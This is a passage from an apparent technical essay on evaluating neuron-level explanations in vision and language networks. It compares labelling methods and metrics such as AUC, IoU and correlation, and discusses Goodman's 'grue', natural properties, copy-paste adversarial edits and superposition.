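| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
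| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

MILAN comes last in every network, and in the ImageNet ResNet-50 its labels do no better than random names did on output units. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are harder to rank. INVERT has the higher AUC in four networks, but it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five. Some of the gaps are no larger than the sampling error. With 50 units, for example, the difference between 0.95 and 0.96 could easily be chance.

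Scores were generally higher in later layers of a ResNet-18. MILAN and FALCON had AUCs around 0.5, which is chance level. To include FALCON, Kopf and colleagues had to switch off its filter, which leaves most units without a label. With the filter on, FALCON labelled only 7, 5 and 15 units in layers 2, 3 and 4, and its MAD on those units was still lower than CLIP-Dissect's and INVERT's.

The comparison doesn't cover network dissection or logical formulas, since Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to one concept.

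### What the image generator can get wrong

A label can score badly because it doesn't fit the unit or because the image generator can't draw it. MILAN often returns labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think these probably lower its scores a lot because they are hard to draw. They add that people should be able to understand a label anyway. This is a fair complaint about "nothing", but anyone can understand "white areas" and check whether a photograph has them.

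The same problem affects the results by layer. Units in early layers tend to respond to simple patterns, which are hard to describe or draw. In the examples from layer 2, the methods mostly labeled these units as more complex things. Those labels are probably wrong, but a correct label might also have scored badly.

Kopf and colleagues checked the generator on class names. Generated and real pictures of the same ImageNet class had fairly similar CLIP embeddings (0.72, where 1 is identical), and networks responded to both in much the same way. For six classes, they repeated the generation with ten random seeds, and the average AUC for each class stayed above 0.99. However, these classes are familiar objects and animals, so the checks don't show that the generator can draw vertical rails or a particular kind of stripe.

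The generator can also depict a concept correctly but too narrowly. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for increasingly general terms, starting from "ladybug" and "pug" and ending at "entity". The pictures for general terms were no more varied than those for specific ones. Fifty pictures of "animal" may therefore show only a few kinds of animal, and the label's score will depend on which kinds.

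Generated pictures also contain things that the label doesn't name. A picture of fishing will usually include water, so a unit that detects water could get a high score for "fishing". Control pictures of lakes with nobody fishing would reveal the mistake only if there were enough of them to affect the average.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the evaluation methods of 19 studies into a common framework. Each method compares the unit's activation on every image (or pixel, or word) with the probability that the label applies there. The studies differ in where the probabilities come from, which images they use and how they compare the probabilities with the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 ways of making this comparison.

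Two of these are recall and precision. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. (Some researchers treat the unit as a detector of the label, which swaps the two names. By the definitions here, the detection accuracy of Makinwa and colleagues is a form of precision.)

For example, take a unit that fires only on pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

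| Label | Active, label fits | Active, label doesn't fit | Inactive, label fits | Inactive, label doesn't fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" is too broad but has full recall, because it fits every picture that activates the unit, while "dog" and "cat" have full precision despite being too narrow. Only IoU scores the correct label higher than all three.

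Human ratings of a unit's top pictures, such as most of those for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, measure only recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests of the metrics themselves. They start with a unit and its correct label, where $c_i$ is 1 if the label applies to image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The Missing Labels test makes the label too narrow by deleting each positive entry with a probability of one half:

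$$c_i^-=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

The Extra Labels test makes the label too broad. It keeps all the positive entries and adds about as many new ones at random:

$$c_i^+=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_i=1\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \dfrac{|c|}{n-|c|}\ \text{ if } c_i=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of images that fit the label and $n$ is the total number of images. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1, then check whether the damaged label scores at least 0.001 lower on average. A metric passes if this happens for more than 90% of units in both tests. They use real units from vision and language models, and simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present.

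| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% | no |
| AUC, as used in *CoSy* and INVERT | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% | no |
| MAD | 60% | 60% | 99% | 100% | no |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
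| F1 (a combination of precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | yes |

None of the other metrics clearly passes. WPMI, on which MILAN and CLIP-Dissect rely, passes with some settings and fails with others.

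AUC fails mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose that an ideal unit fires on a share $\gamma$ of all images. If half of them lose their label, they join the images without the label, where they make up a share of $(\gamma/2)/(1-\gamma/2)$. An image that still has its label only ties with these, and a tie counts as half, so the score becomes

$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma/2}{1-\gamma/2}\approx 1-\frac{\gamma}{4}$$

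For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, like an ImageNet class, AUC drops from 1 to 0.99975, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 no matter how rare the concept is. This is also why INVERT's narrow two-concept formulas could have an almost perfect AUC despite their tiny IoU.

Real labels go wrong in more systematic ways than random deletions and additions, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes can still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for instance, is very sensitive to the unit's average activation.

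In a separate comparison, they used units with known concepts and measured how reliably each metric scores correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by IoU and F1 at 0.81, precision at 0.80, AUC as used in *CoSy* at 0.76, MAD at 0.70 and recall at 0.67. Precision nearly matched IoU despite failing the Missing Labels test, so a metric that fails a test can still be useful, at least for units with a single clear concept.

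IoU passes the tests, but this doesn't answer the earlier objections to it. The tests compare labels of different breadth for a given unit, and they don't correct for searching billions of formulas on the same images.

### What the tests mean for the CoSy ranking

With generated pictures, the pets unit would get the same AUC for "dog" as for "pet", because both sets of pictures activate it fully. If pets made up 1% of the control images, both labels would score 0.995. "Animal" would score about 0.75 if half of the generated animals were pets. The scores can therefore show that a label is too broad, but not that it names only part of what the unit detects. Any one of a polysemantic unit's concepts would seem to explain it perfectly, so an average AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that few units remain unexplained.

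This puts MILAN at a disadvantage because many of its labels are broad, while INVERT and CLIP-Dissect can use the names of individual ImageNet classes. That may explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain an AUC of 0.44, because a broad but correct label should still score above 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues also give a reason for using AUC and MAD with generated pictures. The test treats every control image as lacking the concept, even if some show it. Those images would lower a correct label's score on a metric that passed the Missing Labels test, but they hardly change AUC or MAD. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this use of the two metrics but advise against relying on them alone. They suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, or having a second model check all the images for the concept. Kopf and colleagues had themselves called for additional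 measures in 2024.

### Human ratings beyond the top images

A fairer ranking needs a metric that passes both tests. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*), used the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept. Raters saw a label and 15 images and ticked the images that contained the concept, without knowing which images activated the unit.

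Having three raters check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 per label. Most concepts are also so rare that wrong marks would far outnumber correct ones. The raters made errors in about 13% of their judgements. For a concept present in 50 of the 50,000 images, a rater with this error rate would mark about 6,500 images that don't contain it.

Oikarinen and colleagues made the test affordable by showing raters mostly images that activate the unit strongly and that, according to SigLIP, contain the concept. They gave these images less weight to correct for choosing them more often. Without the correction, correlation fails the Extra Labels test, because the result depends too much on the top images. They also combined the two raters' answers with an initial estimate of how likely the image was to contain the concept. The final cost was $0.72 per label, with two raters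 for each of 90 images.

The table shows the average correlations for 100 random units in each of two networks. "Model" means SigLIP decided which images contain the concept, usually for all the units in the layer. For the human ratings, the initial estimate was the same for every image.

| Method (one label per unit) | ResNet-50, model | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, model | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
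| MILAN | 0.092 | not tested | 0.019 | not tested |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |

MILAN therefore still ranks last under a better metric, as it did in the CoSy ranking. INVERT ranked above CLIP-Dissect in CoSy, but here CLIP-Dissect scores higher in all four columns. The human scores have standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02, so smaller differences in those columns may be due to chance.

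Linear Explanations scores highest in every comparison, but the use of SigLIP in the test favors it. When Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's estimates as the starting point for combining the human answers, Linear Explanations' score for the ViT rose from 0.151 to 0.238, while Describe-and-Dissect's rose from 0.067 to 0.090. Linear Explanations still leads without those estimates, though by only 0.02 over Describe-and-Dissect on the ResNet-50.

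Oikarinen and colleagues drew the test images for the human study from the ImageNet validation set, which was also used to choose the labels for most of these methods. The study is therefore not a held-out check of those labels. The same group's framework paper recommends keeping the images used to choose labels separate from those used to test them.

### Formulas on new images

The SigLIP test also covers logical formulas. It estimates the probability that a formula applies to an image from the probabilities $p$ and $q$ of its concepts, using $pq$ for AND, $1-(1-p)(1-q)$ for OR, and $1-p$ for NOT. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, AND gives 0.4 and OR gives 0.9.

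| Labels | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection, one concept | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Mu and Andreas's formulas, three concepts | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Five activation ranges, one concept each | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Five activation ranges, three concepts each | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT, three concepts | 0.234 | 0.110 |

In the first four rows, the labels were chosen using Broden images and tested on ImageNet, so the test images are new. On the ResNet-50, formulas of three concepts score only 13% higher than network dissection. When La Rosa and colleagues switched from network dissection to three-concept formulas on a ResNet-18, IoU on the images used to choose the labels rose from 0.05 to 0.08, or about 60%. This suggests that much of the improvement in IoU doesn't carry over to new images. The evidence is indirect because the networks and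 metrics differ, and the network dissection labels come from a version that uses a segmentation model.

INVERT allows a cleaner comparison because its dictionary stays the same. Using three concepts raises its score by 25% on the ResNet-50 but lowers it by 18% on the ViT. A longer formula can make a label worse at predicting activations, even though the search chose that formula for its higher AUC. INVERT may have tested its labels on some of the images it used to choose them, so the gain on the ResNet-50 may be too high.

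Single ImageNet classes or categories from INVERT also score higher than three-concept formulas made of Broden's words. Oikarinen and colleagues think that Broden lacks the animal species and similar concepts needed for late units in networks trained on ImageNet. If so, one suitable word describes these units better than three words from a list that lacks it, which is evidence for an incomplete dictionary. But INVERT also uses different images and a different search score, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference. The ViT scores for network dissection and the first two kinds of formula are less informative, because the units studied have no activation maps.

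### Labels that change with the images

A label that describes a unit correctly shouldn't depend much on which pictures happen to be in the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues tested this by relabelling units on 100 random resamples of Broden. They recorded how often the most common label came up and how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the resamples:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
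|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, most common label | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network dissection, most common label | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| CLIP-Dissect, labels covering 90% | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Network dissection, labels covering 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

On the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gives a label other than the usual one in about a third of the resamples. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as a switch between near-synonyms. As the number of ImageNet pictures ranged from 100 to 50,000, one unit's label varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which are at least related, while another's varied between "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

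Switching to a different dataset can matter even more. Oikarinen and colleagues mention earlier work on BERT, a language model, in which neurons seemed to have one clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. They think this happened partly because the researchers looked only at the inputs that activated each neuron most. A label can also be stable but wrong. For example, a union of common colours might win on nearly every resample even if it is the wrong label for the neuron.

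Yan and colleagues also turn the resamples into a set of likely labels for each unit. They add labels in order of frequency until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 resamples, and prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct concept. The proof assumes that the correct concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some fixed margin. If the list lacks the correct concept, the set can contain only substitutes, and the guarantee doesn't apply. An unstable label could even be a sign of a missing concept, since several listed words may fit the unit about equally well when each covers part of what it detects.

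### Counting unexplained units fairly

A fair count of unexplained units would combine these safeguards:

1. **Use the same units for every method.** Draw them at random from one layer and leave none out. When a method returns no label, count the unit as unexplained. Oikarinen and colleagues had to rerun MAIA for about 10 of 100 ResNet-50 units because the first run gave no description, and a count should state how it treats such cases. Report units that never activate separately, since no label could describe them.
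2. **Keep the test images separate.** They should play no part in choosing the labels or in suggesting new words such as "shop".
3. **Have the same judge for every label.** People are best. A model is cheaper, but it shouldn't be related to the one that chose the labels.
4. **Use a metric that penalises both kinds of error.** Correlation does this, and it doesn't require an activation threshold. Also report precision and recall, because they show whether a poor label is too broad or too narrow.
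5. **Set the cut-off with units that have no learned concept.** Run the whole method on shuffled activations and on the same layer of an untrained network, and use the score that only 5% of these units exceed on the test images.

Both baselines in the last step are necessary. Labels for shuffled activations should predict almost nothing on new images, so they give a low cut-off. The default labels of untrained units may still predict something on those images, which would raise the cut-off.

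The label of a unit above this cut-off predicts more than a default would, but it may still be poor. It would be sensible to also report how many units pass several higher cut-offs.

Because every method labels the same units, we can see which units change status. Suppose that 200 of 500 units are unexplained with the old list and that 60 of these pass with the new words. With a 5% baseline, we would expect about ten of the 200 to pass even if the new words added nothing, so the new words would account for roughly 50. If 15 units that used to pass now fail, those should be counted too. At $0.72 per label, human ratings of 500 units with both lists would cost $720, as much as the study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Formulas would cost more because raters have to judge each concept separately.

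## When a combined description names a real concept

A formula can predict a unit's activity on new images and still be a list of things with nothing in common. In the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, unit 12 has the formula "(dining room AND table) OR fire escape". If the unit also fires on new images of dining-room tables and fire escapes, the formula predicts its activity well, but we still wouldn't know whether the unit detects something the two share or detects two unrelated things.

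A well-fitting formula may support up to three claims:

- The formula predicts when the unit fires.
- The unit has one function, so everything on the list activates it for the same reason.
- That function is a concept that people have or could learn.

A list of unrelated items can satisfy the first claim and fail the other two. The formula for sports fields probably satisfies all three. A concept is missing from the dictionary only if the unit has one function, people could name that function, and no entry names it.

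IoU doesn't distinguish units that lack a word from polysemantic units, which mix several things. Mu and Andreas printed their own reading of each unit next to its scores. Across 28 of the first 30 units in their appendix, the 13 whose formulas have related words average an IoU of 0.10 at length 3. The ten polysemantic units average 0.070, and the five that seem to respond to a shared visual pattern that the words don't name average 0.072.

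### Grue and gerrymandered descriptions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". If we take midnight tonight as the cutoff, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts that emeralds dug up tomorrow will be green and the second that they will be blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if the cases that fit it so far are a reason to expect that new ones will, which is true of "green" but not of "grue".

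Formulas for units have the same problem. If a unit detects horizontal bars, its response to the ropes of a boxing ring is a reason to expect a response to a farm gate. If it detects dining tables and fire escapes separately, we can't use its responses to one, however many we record, to predict its response to the other, and we can't use either to predict its response to a third kind of object. A gerrymandered description, whose parts the search joined only because they fit the recorded activations, can at best predict responses to more examples of the things it already names.

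An ordinary held-out check can't detect this. A random split puts pictures of dining tables and fire escapes in both halves, so the list passes. A harder check would leave out a whole kind of object. For example, the researcher would choose a label without using any pictures of fire escapes, then test whether it predicts the unit's response to them.

Such descriptions don't pick out what David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, calls natural properties. Lewis counts any class of things as a property, however arbitrary, so any two things share infinitely many properties, and sharing one doesn't by itself make them alike. Natural properties are the small minority "whose sharing makes for resemblance", and they are also the ones relevant to what things can cause. Grue things needn't resemble each other, since some are green and others blue.

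Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis compares addition with "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", though not perfectly unnatural. By the same standard, "dining table or fire escape" is less natural than "dining table". Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the plainer example of being negatively charged or part of a spoon. They note that some philosophers think talk of naturalness has made metaphysics worse.

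### Whether naturalness depends on the vocabulary

One objection is that a formula contains OR only because the concept list lacks a single term for what the unit detects. Unit 14 has the formula "boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers", and Mu and Andreas think it responds to fences or horizontal lines. If Broden had an entry for horizontal lines, unit 14 might need only one term. Unit 12 would also need only one term if we invented a word, "tabscape", for anything that is a dining table or a fire escape.

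Goodman's example has the same symmetry. "Green" has the awkward definition for a speaker who starts with "grue" and its reverse, "bleen". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains that such a speaker could define "green" as grue before the chosen time and bleen afterwards.

Lewis meets this problem in his account of scientific laws, which depends on how simply a theory can be stated. Any theory can be stated simply, as "everything is F", if we coin a predicate F that is true of exactly the things in worlds where the theory holds. Similarly, adding "whatever activates unit 12" to the concept dictionary would give that unit a formula of length 1 with a perfect IoU, but the formula would not explain the unit. Lewis therefore compares theories only in a vocabulary of perfectly natural properties, and he insists that our interest in a property doesn't make it natural.

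That remedy is hard to use on image networks, because Lewis's examples of perfectly natural properties are things like unit charge, and no one can describe a fence in those terms. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which roughly means trusting a predicate according to its record of past use. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), a 1965 article that its publisher later put online, argues that entrenchment is inadequate. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an evolutionary explanation, on which some predicates seem natural to us because our senses evolved to respond to properties worth tracking. This gives us some reason to trust our own sense of what belongs together, but much less reason to expect the same groupings in a network that learned from labelled photographs.

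The objection is therefore correct that counting ORs can't detect a gerrymandered description. But it is too strong if it means that any list might be a single property for the network. Every unit trivially detects one property, namely whatever makes it fire. If that were enough for a single function, the claim that a unit has one would be true of every unit and therefore uninformative.

A more substantial claim has consequences that don't depend on anyone's vocabulary. If unit 14 detects horizontal lines, it should fire on a venetian blind, and whether it does depends on the network. Vocabulary still affects which names we think of, and so which pictures we try. A failed test counts against the name we proposed, but the items on the list could still share some other property.

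A unit may also respond to a property that people can't see, such as a texture that all its pictures share but no one notices. It would then have a single function that matches no human concept. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that explanations based on such features are unlikely to give us a feeling of understanding. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that human concepts may be social conventions rather than categories in the world, in which case there is little reason to expect a network to learn the same ones.

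### Tests of a single function

The simplest test is to replace the formula's list of concepts with a short name. Annotators would outline everything that fits the name in new pictures, and the researcher would score the name and the formula against the unit in the same way. To pass, the name should score at least as high as the formula. A vague name like "structure" shouldn't pass, because it covers dining tables and fire escapes but also many things that don't activate the unit.

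A second test checks projection directly, using members of the supposed kind that aren't on the list. A list with no common property should fail this test.

Another useful check is whether the rest of the network treats the listed items alike. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* proposes a similar test, in which a unit should be active when the concept is present and removing the unit should destroy the concept's role in prediction. For a list, the researcher would remove the unit and compare the effect on predictions for pictures of each item.

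This comparison is not very informative in the last layer before the output, where Mu and Andreas took their units, because each class score there is a weighted sum of the units' activations. An activation of 5 adds the same amount to the score for "fire escape" whether a table or a fire escape produced it, so items that activate the unit equally have the same effect through it, whatever the unit detects. If the unit is in an earlier layer, later units combine its activation with those of its neighbours, and removing it can have different effects for different items. One can also check, without naming what the items share, whether the same earlier units drive the response to every item. If tables and fire escapes activate unit 12 through separate sets of earlier units, unit 12 probably combines two detectors.

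Units 14 and 12 show how the tests would work. Mu and Andreas judged both units from their formulas and pictures, so the last two rows are suggestions rather than results.

| | Unit 14 | Unit 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of length 3 | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape |
| IoU at lengths 1, 3 and 10 | 0.038, 0.061, 0.081 | 0.042, 0.072, 0.085 |
| Mu and Andreas's reading | fences or horizontal lines | dining rooms, fire escapes and others |
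| Possible short name | horizontal lines | none obvious, perhaps thin bars |
| Unlisted things to try | venetian blinds, shelves, ploughed fields | ladders, bed frames, bicycle racks |

Unit 12 has the higher IoU at every length, although it looks more like a list.

For unit 14, "fence" was available as a single label, since it appears in the ten-concept formula. It can't have scored above the 0.038 of "boxing ring", so the unit probably responds to something that only some fences have. Horizontal lines would fit the ropes of the ring, the rails of the corral and the rows of seats. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees would test this, because a rotated boxing ring is still a boxing ring but its ropes are vertical. If the unit detects horizontal lines, it should stop responding to the ring and start responding to rotated pictures of upright poles. A drop in its response to the ring would be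 weaker evidence on its own, since a network may respond less to any sideways photograph.

The ten-concept formula for unit 14 also includes "horse". The unit may respond to horses or to the fences around them. La Rosa and colleagues propose a measure called label masking that could help distinguish the two. It hides everything in a picture except the labelled region, runs the network again, and uses cosine similarity to compare the unit's new activations with the original ones. If the response disappears when only the horse is visible, "horse" was in the formula because of its surroundings. The edges of the hidden area might activate a unit that detects lines, so the result would need checking with different ways of hiding the background.

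Unit 12 could be detecting thin bars, since fire escapes have railings and dining rooms have chairs with slatted backs. But the three-concept formula picks out the table, and the ten-concept formula adds "NOT chair". Exceptions added this late can depend on a few pictures, so this is only mild evidence against thin bars. If the unit also did not fire on ladders and bed frames but still fired on new dining tables and fire escapes, the list would be the better description.

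### Pasting objects into pictures

Mu and Andreas tested some formulas on altered inputs. For a given scene class, they found the units with the largest weights for that class and picked formulas containing a concept that didn't belong in the scene. They then edited a picture to add or remove that concept and recorded the predictions of the ResNet-18 and three other scene classifiers. They call the edited pictures copy-paste adversarial examples.

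The unit for water that isn't blue is a major contributor to the prediction "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, several networks' predictions changed to "grotto". A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but it didn't have this effect on the other networks.

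They also varied the size and position of the pasted object. If it was too small, the network usually kept its original answer. Otherwise, the igloo produced the intended class quite reliably, while a cradle in a street produced "fire escape" less consistently. Washing machines on a forest path were meant to produce "viaduct", but in some versions the network gave another class, such as "aqueduct".

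The language network was as easy to mislead. For the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer changed from entailment to neutral, because someone else might also be cooking, but the network predicted contradiction, as one would expect from the unit that fires on "nobody".

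Adding "near a couch" to "5 women sit around a table" also made the network output "contradiction". The formula used for this edit includes an extra operator, NEIGHBORS, which matches any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word. This is a crude way to guess a category from one member, and a furniture word outside the five would test whether the guess holds more broadly.

These experiments are good evidence that formulas can predict something new. The search fitted formulas only to activations on unedited inputs, yet edits based on those formulas changed the networks' answers. However, Mu and Andreas present a few successes and no success rate. They also report the networks' answers rather than the unit's activation on each edited picture, so other units could have caused part of the change.

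The experiments provide less evidence about whether a unit has one function. Igloos were already known to activate the clean-room unit, so pasting one in only checks one item on the list of things that activate it, and a list of unrelated items would pass the same test. The unit might instead detect something igloos and clean rooms share, since both are white and fairly smooth. Pasting in a white tent or a brown igloo would be more informative, because a detector for white, smooth things would respond differently from a detector for igloos and clean rooms.

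The blue-water edit worked on several networks, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign of a bias in the training pictures, but they think the igloo's effect is peculiar to one model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features that form reliably across models as special. By that standard, a link between water colour and scene type is less likely to be an accident of one unit than a link between igloos and clean rooms.

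### Fit and accuracy

Mu and Andreas found that a unit's IoU had a correlation of 0.31 with the network's accuracy in vision but −0.60 in language inference. In the language network, IoU accounts for about 36% of the variation in accuracy between units, and longer formulas weaken the correlation.

The opposite signs mean that a formula can fit a unit well without the unit helping the network. A unit that fires on the word "nobody" has a clear function, but the network still makes mistakes when it relies on that unit. Mu and Andreas conclude that the relation between fit and performance depends on which concepts the search can use. The language network's concepts were word cues, which are too simple for the task, while the vision network's were things people had marked in pictures of scenes.

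The vision result may also arise because some scenes are easier to recognise than others. The dictionary includes names of scenes, and the network's task is to name scenes. A unit that matches "auditorium" well will be active mostly on auditoriums, and if auditoriums are easy to recognise, accuracy will be high on those pictures whatever the unit contributes. Comparing pictures of the same scene in which the unit is active with those in which it is inactive would remove some of this effect. Removing the unit would test its contribution more directly.

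Neither correlation shows whether a particular formula describes one concept or several, because a unit that responds to two unrelated but easily recognised scenes could have a high IoU and high accuracy.

### Several concepts sharing one unit

A polysemantic unit may fail every test for a single function even though the network represents each of its concepts cleanly. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units, so each unit takes part in several patterns.

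Suppose that a network stores three concepts in two units, A and B. A cat activates A, a tree activates B, and a car activates both less strongly. Later units recover each concept with a simple sum and turn negative results into zero (the numbers are invented):

| Picture shows | A | B | Cat: A − B | Tree: B − A | Car: A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
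| a car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a cat and a tree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct formula for unit A is "cat OR car". Both words are ordinary, and adding a new dictionary entry would not improve the formula. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the same pair to argue that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" is only a mixture. In the last row, the network mistakes a cat next to a tree for a car, so this arrangement works well only if the concepts rarely appear together.

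If polysemantic units arise this way, the problem is the choice to label single units, not the dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that many researchers now doubt the simple mapping from units to features and assume superposition instead. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" now usually means a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of learned directions, using only a few at a time. In the example, it might recover the separate patterns for cat, tree and car from the two units. Mu and Andreas had already warned that labeling single units can't reveal concepts spread over several, and that failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept.

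The evidence that better directions would explain the unexplained units is encouraging but indirect. In work on encoding-decoding direction pairs, about 80% of the learned directions passed the 0.04 cut-off, compared with 65% of the forty sampled units in Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18. These figures come from different experiments, and a method that learns its directions has an advantage over one that uses the existing units. Even with that advantage, about a fifth of the directions had no match in the concept list.

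Splitting a layer into features doesn't guarantee labels that hold on new inputs either, since most of the rules found for a language model's extracted features failed a held-out test. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses the hope that a large enough network would have a separate unit for each concept now seen only in polysemantic units. One way to check would be to train wider versions of the same network and look for separate units for dining tables and fire escapes.

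Superposition also can't be the full explanation for image networks. Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet cut the number of concepts its units matched by 80%. If concepts lay in directions that were unrelated to single units, the rotation would hardly have changed that number.

Superposition and a missing word predict different results when a researcher uses an autoencoder to split the layer into new features and labels them from the old dictionary. Unit 12 should separate into a feature for dining tables and another for fire escapes, each matching a listed word. For unit 14, the ropes, rails and rows of seats should stay together in one feature that still has no good match. The researcher would need to choose the number of features carefully, because an autoencoder with far too many could put boxing-ring ropes and corral rails in separate features, making one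 real concept look like several.
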